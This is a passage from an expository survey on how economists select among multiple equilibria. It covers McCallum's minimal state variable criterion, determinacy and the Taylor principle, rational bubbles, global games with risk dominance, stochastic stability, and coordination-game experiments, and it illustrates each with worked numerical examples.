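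These comparisons depend mainly on how sensitive outcomes are to expectations, which economists can try to measure, and they don't require anyone to carry out an endless chain of reasoning. The test is more convincing as a warning than as a rule for selection, because it can reject a model's only equilibrium or accept several.

Public announcements can also make prices harder to predict. Guesnerie describes work by Gabriel Desgranges and Stéphane Gauthier on a crop market whose sensitivity to expectations is sometimes above 1 (the sensitive case) and sometimes below 1 (the calm case), but below 1 on average. If nobody knows which case applies, farmers can deduce the price. If many farmers find out but others don't, the price becomes unpredictable in the sensitive case. It then becomes unpredictable in the calm case too, because the uninformed farmers can't tell the two apart. A central bank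 that truthfully announced that the market was calm could therefore make the price unpredictable if only some people believed the announcement.

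## Selection by simplicity and by ruling out explosive paths

The farmers and depositors in the last two sections each had to forecast one figure, such as this year's price or failure rate. Someone who buys a share also cares what it will sell for next year, which depends on the price buyers then expect for the year after, and so on. So she needs a forecast for every future year, and infinitely many such forecasts can be accurate.

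Take an asset that pays 5 dollars a year forever, when savers can earn 5% interest elsewhere. Buyers will pay whatever price gives them the same 5%:

price(t) = [5 + expected price(t+1)] / 1.05.

If everyone expects a price of 100 forever, the asset is worth 105/1.05 = 100. But suppose it sells for 110 and everyone expects 110.50 next year. A buyer then ends up with 115.50, which is 5% more than she paid. In general, the forecast

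price(t) = 100 + c(1.05)^t

is accurate for every value of c. With c = 10, the price reaches about 215 after 50 years and 1,415 after 100. Economists call 100 the fundamental value, since it is what the payments themselves are worth. The rest is a rational bubble, which buyers pay for only because they correctly expect later buyers to pay even more.

The equation links each year's price to the next, but there is no last year to start from. If the issuer were certain to buy the asset back for 100 dollars in year 50, c would have to be zero. Negative values of c are easier to rule out. With c = −10, the price would be below zero after 48 years, and no owner would sell at a negative price when she could throw the asset away instead.

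### The simplest solution

McCallum's *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (1981; journal version 1983) proposed what economists now call the minimal state variable criterion. Forecasters should use a set of variables so small that dropping any of them would leave the model without a solution for some of the parameter values it allows. In the asset example, they can drop the term (1.05)^t because a price of 100 solves the equation without it, so c is zero.

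Some economists had concluded that rational expectations was a poor theory because it allowed several solutions. McCallum showed that adaptive expectations, in which people correct a fraction of their last error, have the same problem if people may add arbitrary terms to their forecasts. Adaptive expectations then allow even more solutions, because the added term can grow at a range of rates, while under rational expectations it can grow at only a single rate.

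Dropping unnecessary variables doesn't always leave a single solution. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, discusses a central bank that sets money growth by looking at last year's inflation. Suppose money grows by m% for each 1% of inflation last year, and people hold 4% less money for each extra point of inflation they expect. If they forecast that inflation will be k times last year's, and nothing random happens, the forecast is accurate when

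4k² − 5k + m = 0.

If m is 1.5, k can be 0.5 or 0.75. Both rules use the same variable, and inflation dies away under both. McCallum chooses between them by looking at the case where m is 0. Last year's inflation then has no influence on money growth, so the simplest forecast ignores it and k is 0. The equation's other solution is 1.25. As m rises from 0 to 1.5, the solution that started at 0 rises to 0.5 and the one that started at 1.25 falls to 0.75. McCallum therefore keeps 0.5. Scarth argues in *A note on non-uniqueness in rational expectations models* that economists can sometimes defend such a choice better by studying how the economy moves over time than by looking at special parameter values.

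McCallum later added the condition that solutions be linear, which he admitted he had taken for granted. In 1991, Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld had found a bubble that depended only on the one variable already in the minimal set, but depended on it nonlinearly.

None of this explains why real buyers would settle on c = 0. McCallum hypothesizes that they do, and argues that this is more plausible than it looks because the bubble-free value of k is one of only two possible values, even though the bubble-free price is one of infinitely many possible starting prices. This argument is weak, because people don't pick at random from either set. It seems more relevant that every buyer can calculate 100 from the payments and the interest rate, but has no reason to expect c = 10 rather than c = 11.

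### The path that stays bounded

Macroeconomists more often select the path that doesn't explode. A model is determinate if it has exactly one such path of accurate expectations. For example, suppose a central bank raises its interest rate by φ points for every point of inflation above its target. If savers always require the same return after inflation, the interest rate also has to rise by one point for every point of inflation they expect next year. Together these conditions give

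inflation(t) = expected inflation(t+1) / φ,

where inflation is in points above the target. The table shows accurate forecasts that start one point above it.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 | 57.7 |
| φ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

When φ is 1.5, inflation explodes in every accurate forecast except the one in which it is at its target every year. When φ is 0.5, inflation returns to the target from any starting point, so there is a continuum of bounded paths. Irrelevant events can also affect inflation. If people believe that inflation rises by a point when a coin lands heads and falls by a point when it lands tails, they can be right. The coin's average effect is zero, so their forecast for next year is still half of this year's inflation.

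Olivier Blanchard and Charles Kahn published the general test in 1980. It compares the number of independent ways a path can die away with the number of variables whose current values the past has fixed. If the two are equal, there is normally one bounded path. In the example, nothing in the past fixes this year's inflation, so a single bounded path requires that deviations have no way to die away, which means φ must be above 1. The asset passes the same test because its bubble grows by 5% a year.

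The lesson for a central bank is to raise interest rates by more than one percentage point for each point that inflation rises, which economists call the Taylor principle, after John Taylor. In 2000, Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that the Federal Reserve raised rates by less than one point per point of inflation until 1980 and by more than one point afterwards. Many economists concluded that the Fed had brought inflation under control by making the economy determinate.

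Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, points out that this mechanism differs from the usual account, in which higher interest rates reduce spending and so bring inflation down. In the model, a larger φ makes any gap between inflation and the target grow faster, and inflation stays at the target only because every other starting point leads to an explosive path. He also doubts that anyone can measure φ. If inflation never takes an explosive path, nobody observes how the bank would respond to one. Suppose the bank sometimes departs from its rule, and 70% of each departure carries over into the next year. An economist who compares interest rates with inflation will then estimate a response of 0.7, whatever φ is.

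McCallum objects that assuming stability is partly self-defeating, because economists often use a model to find out whether a policy is stable. In the money example, suppose the bank cuts money growth by 12.5% for each 1% of inflation last year. The minimal solution is then k = −1.25, so inflation alternates between positive and negative, with each swing a quarter larger than the last. This result is a useful warning against reacting too strongly to inflation. An economist who accepted only bounded solutions would find none if the economy started with any inflation, and might conclude that the model was at fault.

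Even when only one path is bounded, people may not be able to deduce that they should expect it. *Coordination on Saddle-Path Solutions* (Evans and Guesnerie, 2003) applies the local eductive test to this problem. If everyone responds to expectations in the same way, and it is common knowledge that the economy will stay close to the path, people can deduce that they should expect the path. If they respond in different ways, as in an economy with several industries, the conditions are stricter and the deduction can fail.

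### When bubbles can last

Economists usually rule out a bubble in an asset's price because somebody would be making a mistake. Suppose people live forever and the asset sells for 110. An owner who never sells will receive payments worth only 100, so she would gain 10 by selling and never buying it back. Every owner can see this, so they all want to sell. The formal version of this argument is the transversality condition, which is roughly that people don't plan to hold wealth they will never spend.

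People with finite lives can sell the bubble to the next generation. In *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (1985), Jean Tirole worked out when this can continue. A bubble has to grow at the rate of interest. If interest is 5% and the economy grows by 3%, a bubble that starts at a tenth of annual national income would exceed annual national income after about 120 years. The young would eventually be unable to afford it. People who foresaw this wouldn't buy shortly before then, so nobody would buy earlier either.

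This argument fails if the economy grows at least as fast as the interest rate. Tirole's condition is that growth exceeds the interest rate that would apply without a bubble. A bubble raises the interest rate because it absorbs savings that people would otherwise invest in capital. The largest bubble the economy can support raises the interest rate until it equals the growth rate, and then stays the same size relative to national income. Smaller bubbles shrink relative to income.

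Money can be a bubble of this kind. Paper money pays nothing, so its fundamental value is zero, but the young accept it from the old because they expect the next generation to accept it from them. *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle* (Angeletos and Lian, 2022) discusses Paul Samuelson's 1958 model of such an economy. The model has one steady state in which nobody trades money and another in which money allows trades that benefit everyone. A general rule against bubbles would leave only the first. McCallum's criterion doesn't formally cover the model, because it isn't linear, but the model shows that a bubble-free forecast is not always the more realistic one.

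### Explosive inflation

The argument about owners who never sell also fails for inflation. When prices rise faster and faster, people hold less and less money in real terms, so nobody accumulates wealth that they never spend. Cochrane concludes that nothing in economics rules out the explosive paths in the table, and he adds that hyperinflations have happened. If he is right, raising φ above 1 doesn't determine inflation.

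Cochrane points out that a government's promise to stop inflation if it gets out of hand would not necessarily prevent that inflation from starting. Suppose the central bank promises to drop its rule once inflation is more than 50 points above target and to return inflation to target the next year. With φ = 1.5, people could still accurately forecast inflation of 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on up to 57.7 points above target, followed by a return to target. To exclude that forecast, the government would have to promise a policy under which no prices could balance supply and demand, such as fixing the price of money in gold while refusing to issue the money that people want at that price. Cochrane describes this as a threat to "blow up the economy", and doubts that anyone believes governments would carry it out when they know how to end an inflation without it.

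McCallum (2008), in *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, replied to an earlier draft of Cochrane's article. He agreed that the transversality condition doesn't exclude explosive inflation, but argued that people couldn't learn to expect it. He tested this using the least-squares learning described earlier, under favourable conditions. People collect more data every year, the economy doesn't change, and they estimate the right kind of rule. If they can't learn a path even then, he argues, it is hard to see how they would come to expect it in a real economy.

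In a variant of the inflation example, suppose people don't yet know this year's inflation when they make their forecasts. They expect inflation to be multiplied by k every year, so they expect next year's inflation to be k² times last year's. With φ = 1.5, this year's inflation is then k²/1.5 times last year's, and the forecast is accurate only if k is 0 or 1.5. If people start with k = 1.4, they find that inflation was multiplied by 1.31. If they adopt each result as their new k, the next results are 1.14 and 0.86, and k falls toward 0. If they start with k = 1.6, the results are 1.71 and then 1.94, and k keeps rising.

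So learning does lead away from the explosive forecast, as McCallum says. In this variant, though, it leads to stable inflation only if people start below 1.5. If they start above that, it leads to even faster inflation. McCallum's reply shows that people are unlikely to settle on one particular explosive path, but it doesn't rule out explosive inflation.

The test also depends on what people can see. In McCallum's calculation, people forecast using the central bank's departures from its own rule, which households don't usually observe. Angeletos and Lian note that economists still disagree about how much this matters. Cochrane had dismissed learnability in the draft as one of many "almost philosophical principles" for removing unwanted equilibria. He would rather change the model so that the government doesn't adjust taxes to match changes in the real value of its debt. Prices then have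 to settle at the level where the debt is worth what future budget surpluses will repay.

### When people can't learn the simplest solution

McCallum's two criteria can conflict. Suppose φ is 0.5. The simplest accurate forecast is still that inflation will be at its target every year. But if people expect inflation to stay one point above target, it will be two points above. If they then expect two points, it will be four. As people learn from each outcome, they move further from the simplest forecast, so it fails the test that McCallum used to rule out explosive inflation.

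Evans and Honkapohja had stressed an example in which people can't learn the minimal solution but can learn an alternative. McCallum (2002), in *Consistent Expectations, Rational Expectations, Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies, and Least-Squares Learnability*, answers that the parameter values in their example produce implausible discontinuities, so the model isn't well formulated. McCallum (2003), in *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution is E-Stable*, then extended the claim to every linear model that is well formulated. (RE stands for rational expectations, and E-stability is the condition for learning described earlier.)

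The inflation example has a discontinuity at φ = 1. Suppose the bank permanently sets its rate a tenth of a point higher than its rule requires. In the simplest solution, inflation is one point below target if φ is 1.1 and one point above target if φ is 0.9. The effect grows without limit as φ approaches 1 from either side. Economists could reasonably distrust a model that behaves this way, but if they exclude values of φ below 1 for this reason, the criterion no longer helps where it seemed most useful, because those values leave many bounded paths. *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* makes a similar criticism, that McCallum's method also fails where the usual stability conditions fail to select a single bounded solution.

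### Slightly imperfect memory

Angeletos and Lian offer a different reason to expect the simplest solution, and it applies even when φ is below 1. In their model, people spend more this year if they expect others to spend more next year, because higher spending raises incomes and inflation. In the simplest version,

spending(t) = δ × average expectation of spending(t+1),

where spending is in percent above normal and δ is above 1 if φ is below 1.

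Suppose δ is 1.25 and everyone spends 1% more than normal after a coin lands heads. If everyone remembers the coin toss forever, their expectations can be accurate as long as spending is 0.8% above normal the next year, 0.64% the year after, and so on. People spend extra each year because they expect spending to be above normal the following year too.

Now suppose that 1% of those who know about the coin are replaced each year by people who don't. After k years, a share 0.99^k of the population still knows. Only these people expect extra spending next year, so next year's extra spending has to be larger to justify this year's. If s(k) is the extra spending k years after the coin toss, then

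s(k+1) = s(k) / (1.25 × 0.99^k).

At first the divisor is above 1 and the extra spending shrinks, falling to less than 0.1% of its original size after 23 years. By then fewer than 80% of people remember the coin, so the divisor is below 1 and the extra spending starts to grow. It passes its original size in year 46, and by year 100 it would be hundreds of billions of times larger. If people are sure that spending will stay within some limit, they can't expect this, so their only consistent response to the coin is to ignore it from the start.

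The same reasoning removes every bounded solution except the simplest, however slowly people forget. It applies even if nobody forgets, as long as people worry that others will, or that others will have the same worry. But the memory has to fade completely, because if a fixed share of people, above 80%, always remembered the coin, the coin could still affect spending when δ is 1.25.

People might not need to remember the coin if they can see last year's spending, which already reflects it. Angeletos and Lian find that the extra solutions still disappear if each person sees last year's spending with a small private error, but survive if everyone sees exactly the same figure and everyone knows this. This exception matters because governments publish statistics on spending and inflation. Angeletos and Lian reply that most people pay imperfect attention to such figures. They also give a version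 in which everyone sees past spending perfectly but doesn't know one small influence on it, and again only the simplest solution survives.

Their result doesn't settle Cochrane's objection. They still assume that spending and inflation stay within limits, and they say the government needs a credible commitment to stop explosive paths. Bassetto (2024), in slides also titled *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, points out that under both the Taylor principle and the debt-based model that Cochrane suggests, determinacy depends on what people expect to happen in the very distant future. It isn't obvious that they would believe or even understand promises about it, and he presents imperfect memory as a response to this weakness. He also asks whether simple solutions might attract people just because they are simple.

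The result is also local, because it assumes everyone knows which steady state the economy is near. In Samuelson's model, it rules out random fluctuations around a steady state but doesn't determine whether people will accept money.

The running example has the same limitation. Suppose depositors react to the failure rate they expect for next year, so that this year's rate is f(next year's expected rate). Constant forecasts of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 are all accurate. So is a forecast that starts at 0.2, continues with 0.212 and 0.225, and rises gradually toward 0.4. This path never explodes, because a probability can't exceed 1. Every accurate path that starts strictly between 0.1 and 0.8 converges to 0.4, even though learning from past errors moves forecasts away from 0.4.

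If depositors are sure that the rate will stay close to 0.1, 0.1 forever is the only accurate forecast, since any small departure grows by about 27% a year. The same is true of 0.8, while many paths stay close to 0.4. Determinacy therefore favours 0.1 and 0.8 over 0.4, but only for depositors who already know roughly which one to expect. McCallum's criterion would exclude the gradual paths as needlessly complicated, but it doesn't distinguish between 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, because each is a constant.

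## Selection by payoffs, risk and private information

The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.8 are equally simple, but depositors lose very different amounts under them. Game theorists have two criteria for comparing equilibria by what people gain and lose, and these often select different equilibria.

A simple investment game shows how. Many people each decide whether to put money into a new project. Investing pays

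θ − 1 + l,

where θ measures how good conditions are and l is the share of the others who invest. Staying out pays 0. If θ is above 1, investing is profitable even for someone who does it alone. If θ is below 0, it loses money even when everyone joins in. For values in between, this is a coordination game. When θ is 0.4, for example, an investor gains 0.4 if everyone else invests and loses 0.6 if nobody else does. If people believed a published forecast that everyone would invest, it would come true, and so would a forecast that nobody would.

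### Better for everyone, or safer

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out both criteria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it is better for everyone than the other equilibria. When θ is 0.4, "all invest" is payoff dominant because everyone gets 0.4 instead of 0.

Risk dominance depends on what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. With two players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of their losses is larger. If both players invest, one who switches loses 0.4, so the product is 0.16. If both stay out, one who switches loses 0.6, so the product is 0.36, and "none invest" is risk dominant. In general, investing is risk dominant when θ² is larger than (1 − θ)², which means θ is above 1/2.

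When the players are in identical positions, an easier way to get the same answer is to assume that each player thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out. At θ = 0.4, investing then has an average payoff of −0.1, so staying out is better.

The two depositors with 100 dollars each face the same conflict. Both are better off in the equilibrium where both stay. But a depositor loses only 10 dollars by withdrawing when the other stays, compared with 25 by staying when the other withdraws. Multiplying the two depositors' losses gives 100 for leaving the first equilibrium and 625 for leaving the second, so withdrawing is risk dominant.

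Talking may not solve this for the depositors, because one who withdraws gets more if the other stays, so she would promise to stay even if she meant to withdraw. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe a similar problem in the investment game. If each player also gains a little whenever the other invests, even if she stays out herself, she wants the other to invest whatever she plans to do, so neither can fully trust the other's claim that conditions look good. But if the other's investment does her no good when she stays out, honest reports can be an equilibrium, and the players can reach the outcome that is better for both.

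Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the criteria conflict. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and adopted risk dominance.

Neither criterion applies directly to the running example, because f describes how depositors respond to a forecast but not what they gain or lose. If depositors are better off when the bank survives, payoff dominance favours 0.1. In a game like the one above, the risk-dominant outcome is the one with the larger basin of attraction. At θ = 0.4, for example, a player stays out if they put the chance of the other investing below 0.6. In the running example, the basin of 0.8 covers 60% of the range, so a rough analogue of risk dominance favours 0.8. The analogue is rough because measuring the forecast on a different scale would change the widths of the basins.

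### A small private error

The main argument for risk dominance comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993). In a global game, nobody sees the conditions, θ, exactly. Each person gets a private signal equal to θ plus her own error. Suppose that people start with no idea what θ is, and that the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.1.

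Anyone whose signal is below 0 expects to lose money whatever the others do, so she stays out, while anyone whose signal is above 1 invests. For someone with a signal of 0.1, the best case is that everyone with a signal above 0 invests. But she thinks there is a 24% chance that any given person's signal is below 0, so investing pays her at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, and she stays out too. The same goes for everyone with a signal below 0.148. Knowing this, people can rule out investing for somewhat higher signals, and similar reasoning works downward from 1.

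| Round of reasoning | Stay out if signal is below | Invest if signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the sixth round, someone with a signal of 0.4 can rule out investing. With a smaller error, each round rules out less. If σ is 0.01, the first round moves the cutoffs only to 0.027 and 0.973, but their limit is still 0.5.

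To see why the limit is 0.5, suppose everyone invests if their signal is above some cutoff, and consider a person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. The others who invest are those with higher signals. Her signal doesn't tell her whether her own error was unusually high or low, so she could be anywhere in the ranking of signals, and she treats every value of l from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average value of l is 0.5, so her expected payoff from investing is the cutoff minus 0.5. She must be indifferent between investing and staying out, so the cutoff is 0.5.

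So people invest when their signal is above 1/2 and stay out when it is below, which is the risk-dominant choice. When θ is between 0 and 1/2, most people stay out even though they would all gain if everyone invested. A forecaster who knew θ and σ could make only one accurate forecast of how many people will invest. If θ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1, 16% of people get signals above 0.5 and invest. If σ is 0.01, practically nobody does.

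The result holds for any nonzero errors, however small. Suppose there are two players, σ is 0.006, and both get a signal of 0.4. Each is more than 99% sure that θ is above 0.2. Each is more than 99% sure that the other is 99% sure of this, and the same holds for ten levels of belief about belief. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both could safely invest, provided each expected the other to. Here both stay out, because at some higher level of belief the doubt is large enough to start the elimination.

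Morris and Shin argue that people can reach the same decision with very little reasoning, although working through the full argument seems to take even more than Guesnerie's farmers needed. Each person can estimate θ from their signal, assume that every value of l is equally likely, and choose the action that is better on average. That assumption is exactly right only for a person at the cutoff, but it leads everyone else to the correct action too.

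The argument also works when people are fully informed about conditions. Morris and Shin describe investors spread along a line, with conditions improving steadily from one end to the other. Each investor knows the conditions everywhere, but her payoff depends on how many of her neighbours invest. Those near the bad end stay out, which discourages their neighbours from investing, while those near the good end invest and encourage theirs. The boundary is again at 1/2. The argument depends on people dealing with others whose situation differs slightly from their own.

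Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, players choose the risk-dominant outcome as the errors in their private information vanish. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended part of this result to any number of players and actions, provided that players want to do more of something when others do more of it. Small errors still leave a single outcome in these games, but which one may depend on the details of the errors. In one model of a currency crisis that Morris and Shin describe, the outcome depends on whether the one large trader or the many small ones are better informed.

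Guesnerie points out that private errors may instead make the outcome harder to deduce where people want to do less of something when others do more, as in the farmers' market.

Bank runs fit the theory imperfectly because the incentive to withdraw doesn't always grow with the number of people withdrawing. Once a bank is certain to run out of money, further withdrawals reduce what anyone else can gain by withdrawing. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner still found a single equilibrium when the errors in people's private information are uniformly distributed. Morris and Shin say they don't know whether that holds for other distributions.

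According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024), a large applied literature followed Morris and Shin's 1998 model of currency attacks. Harrison and Jara-Moroni say in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (2020) that experiments strongly support this method of selection.

### Rare mistakes over a long time

People can also reach the risk-dominant outcome with hardly any reasoning. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models people who move toward whichever action has been doing best, but occasionally act at random. An outcome is stochastically stable if people still spend a substantial share of their time there as these random actions become extremely rare. In two-player, two-action games where both players do best by matching, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant one. H. Peyton Young published a similar model,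 also in 1993.

Suppose ten investors face the same choice every year, with θ fixed at 0.4. Each does whatever would have been best against the other nine last year, but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite. If everyone is investing, four mistakes in the same year are enough to make the rest stop. If nobody is investing, it takes seven mistakes in the same year to get everyone to invest. Four or more mistakes happen about once in 500,000 years, and seven or more about once in 860 billion years, so over a long enough period the group spends almost all its time not investing.

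This can take so long that, on any human timescale, the starting point determines the outcome, as it did for an agency that learns from past errors. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, ten people who start out investing will probably continue for hundreds of thousands of years, and 100 people would take about 10^52 years to stop. If the chance is 10%, the ten investors stop after about 80 years on average and take about 110,000 years to start again. So the theory is more useful for small groups that make frequent mistakes. Waiting times can also be much shorter if people often fail to pick the best response in the ordinary course of learning.

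Selection also depends on how mistakes occur and how people learn. Tieman and Houba (1998), in *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2 × 2 Coordination Games*, let the mistake rate vary randomly over time. People then spend longer in the risk-dominated equilibrium than the standard model predicts for the same average rate, because a year with a high mistake rate raises the chance of seven mistakes proportionally more than the chance of four. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that the payoff-dominant outcome can be selected if people copy whoever did best instead of working out their own best response.

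### When everyone sees the same signal

The global-games result depends on people being unsure where they rank among the others. Information that everyone shares can remove that uncertainty.

Suppose that an agency publishes an estimate y of θ, and that its error has a standard deviation of τ. Everyone combines y with a private signal whose error has a standard deviation of σ. Morris and Shin calculate

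γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

If γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28, there is only one equilibrium. If γ is larger, there are several equilibria for some values of y.

The public estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to bring back several equilibria. When σ is 0.1, τ only has to be below about 0.17, and when σ is 0.01, it has to be below about 0.053. In both cases, the public estimate can be less accurate than each person's private signal. It has this influence because people can also use it to judge what others are likely to think. If a precise public estimate is 0.5 and someone's combined estimate is 0.45, she can tell that her own signal was lower than most and that the others are probably more optimistic than she is, so she no longer thinks she could be anywhere in the ranking.

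For example, suppose σ and τ are both 0.1 and the agency publishes an estimate of 0.4. Then γ is about 67. In one equilibrium, people invest if their combined estimate is above a cutoff close to 0, and in another the cutoff is close to 1. Almost everyone's combined estimate will be between the two cutoffs, so nearly everyone invests in the first equilibrium and nearly nobody does in the second.

A published forecast is a public signal, and it may tell people directly what others will do rather than only estimate θ. Suppose that everyone's private signal is near 0.4 and the agency forecasts that everyone will invest. If people believe the forecast and think that the others believe it too, they expect l to be 1. Investing then pays about 0.4, so they all invest. If the agency had instead forecast that nobody would invest, that forecast would also have been accurate. People's private signals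 still contain errors, but the errors no longer determine what they do. An agency that everyone believes therefore has the same choice of forecasts as before.

Markets can produce public signals without anyone publishing a forecast. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that a market price can bring back several equilibria, because it reveals part of what traders know privately. The price becomes more informative as traders' private information improves. Suppose the error in the price is always twice the private error. With private errors of 0.1, γ is about 3.5 and there is one equilibrium. With private errors of 0.05, γ is about 14 and there can be several. Very precise private information, which was supposed to select a single outcome, can therefore allow several. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, put this kind of public information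 first among three objections to the theory and call prices an especially important source of it.

Policy can have the same effect. In another 2006 article, Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan considered a government that can raise interest rates to defend its currency. A very weak government wouldn't find the defence worthwhile, and a very strong one wouldn't need it. Everyone can therefore infer from a rise in rates that the government is somewhere in between, where speculators' expectations of one another matter most. Several equilibria can then exist, including one in which the government never raises rates because speculators wouldn't respond to a rise.

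### Other small changes select other outcomes

Even when private information leaves only one outcome, a different kind of private information might have left another. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) illustrate this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* with Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 story about automatic messages.

Two players, Ann and Bob, are deciding whether to invest. θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only Ann sees which it is. If θ is 0.4, her computer sends Bob's a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

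1. If θ is −0.4, Ann stays out.
2. If Bob receives nothing, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4 and that Ann is staying out. He stays out too.
3. If Ann's computer sends a message and gets no reply, she knows that θ is 0.4. But she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that her message got lost and that Bob is staying out. Investing pays at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so she stays out.

The same argument applies to Bob if he has received one message, to Ann if she has received one reply, and so on for any number of messages. So they stay out even after exchanging 50 messages, when both know that θ is 0.4, both know that the other knows this, and so on for many levels.

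In another version of the game, 1.2 replaces −0.4. If θ is 1.2, Ann invests whatever Bob does. If Bob receives nothing, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she is investing, so he invests. If Ann sends a message and gets no reply, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that Bob is investing. Her expected payoff from investing is at least 0.4 − 1/3, which is positive, so she invests too. Both invest however many messages they exchange.

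An observer who met Ann and Bob after 50 messages could question them about dozens of levels of belief without finding any difference between the two versions. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this problem is general. They assume that every action is clearly best under some possible conditions. If an action survives the elimination of actions that are never a best response, a small change in beliefs can then make it the only one to survive. So a criterion such as risk dominance can't add any prediction that holds for all nearby beliefs. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, they extend the argument to repeated games.

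A public estimate can also select either outcome while leaving only one equilibrium. If σ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 raises the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.73, and an estimate of 0.6 lowers it to about 0.27. Someone who is fairly sure that conditions are halfway between good and bad will therefore stay out if the estimate is 0.4 and invest if it is 0.6.

Defenders of global games answer that some of these changes in beliefs aren't really small. In the version where Ann and Bob invest, they started out thinking there was a 50% chance that θ was 1.2. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris (1997) considered only changes under which people are almost certain from the outset that the payoffs are the ordinary ones. At θ = 0.4, a change of that kind can make staying out the only outcome, but it can't make investing the only outcome, because a small initial doubt can spread only if people act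 on it when they are about half sure of what the other will do. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will stay out will stay out too, since 40% is enough, but investing takes a 60% chance that the other will invest.

Weinstein and Yildiz accept this for situations that begin with known odds and then give people private signals. But they think that many situations don't begin this way. People just have beliefs about conditions and about one another's beliefs, and an economist can observe only the first few levels of these beliefs. This description seems to fit a depositor who hears a rumour about her bank better than one in which she knows the odds of every signal.

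Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that Weinstein and Yildiz's test is often unnecessarily demanding, because it drops every assumption about payoffs that people might share. For example, everyone in the investment game may know that the project could never be worth joining alone, which means θ is always below 1. The version in which Ann and Bob invest then has no starting point, since it needs a case in which Ann would invest whatever Bob did. The elimination in the global game also loses its upper starting point, so investing and staying out could both survive for signals above 1/2. The elimination that starts from low signals still works, so at θ = 0.4, with small enough private errors and no public signal, people would still stay out.

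## What people do in experiments with several possible outcomes

The theories in the last four sections often predict different outcomes for the same game. Robert Lucas argued in 1986 that economists should treat claims about which equilibria are stable as hypotheses to test in experiments, and several groups have since done so. In most of these experiments, students sit at separate computers, can't talk to one another, and earn money that depends on their choices.

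### The best outcome or the first one

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) asked groups of 14 to 16 people to pick a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Each person got 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents for every point of the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents for every point of their own number. Everyone picking the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is, but each person earns $1.30 if they all pick 7 and only 70 cents if they all pick 1. Few people started at 1, but within a few rounds the lowest number in every group was 1, and most of the other people had lowered their numbers too.

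Payoff dominance predicts 7, so it fails here. One cautious player is enough to spoil the result. Suppose each player in a group of 16 has a 95% chance of picking 7 and otherwise picks 1. The chance that a player's 15 partners all pick 7 is then only 46%. Picking 7 beats picking 1 only if that chance is above 50%, so each player should pick 1. With only one partner, the chance would be 95%, and pairs did usually reach 7. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to this kind of uncertainty about other players, which the usual criteria for selecting equilibria don't explain.

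One cautious person matters much less if earnings depend on the group's median choice instead of its minimum. When Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) used the median in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, groups settled at whatever median they had produced in the first round instead of falling to the lowest choice.

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested how much the first round matters. Groups of seven picked numbers from 1 to 14 for 15 rounds, and each person's earnings depended on their own number and the group's median. The game had two equilibria, at 3 and 12, and people earned almost twice as much at 12. The best response was closer to 3 if the median was 7 or less, and closer to 12 if it was 8 or more. Groups that started at 7 or below moved down to 3, and groups that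 started at 8 or above moved up to 12. Under the learning theories, forecasts of 0.39 and 0.41 in the running example should behave the same way. People in the low groups could see from their payoff tables that 12 was better for everyone, but none of them could move the median alone.

However, the first round may not cause the later ones. Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that a group of unusually risk-averse people might start low and stay low because they are risk-averse, and would have ended up low wherever they started. The best evidence against this explanation comes from experiments, such as the next one, in which the researchers choose a group's history.

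### The better outcome or the safer choice

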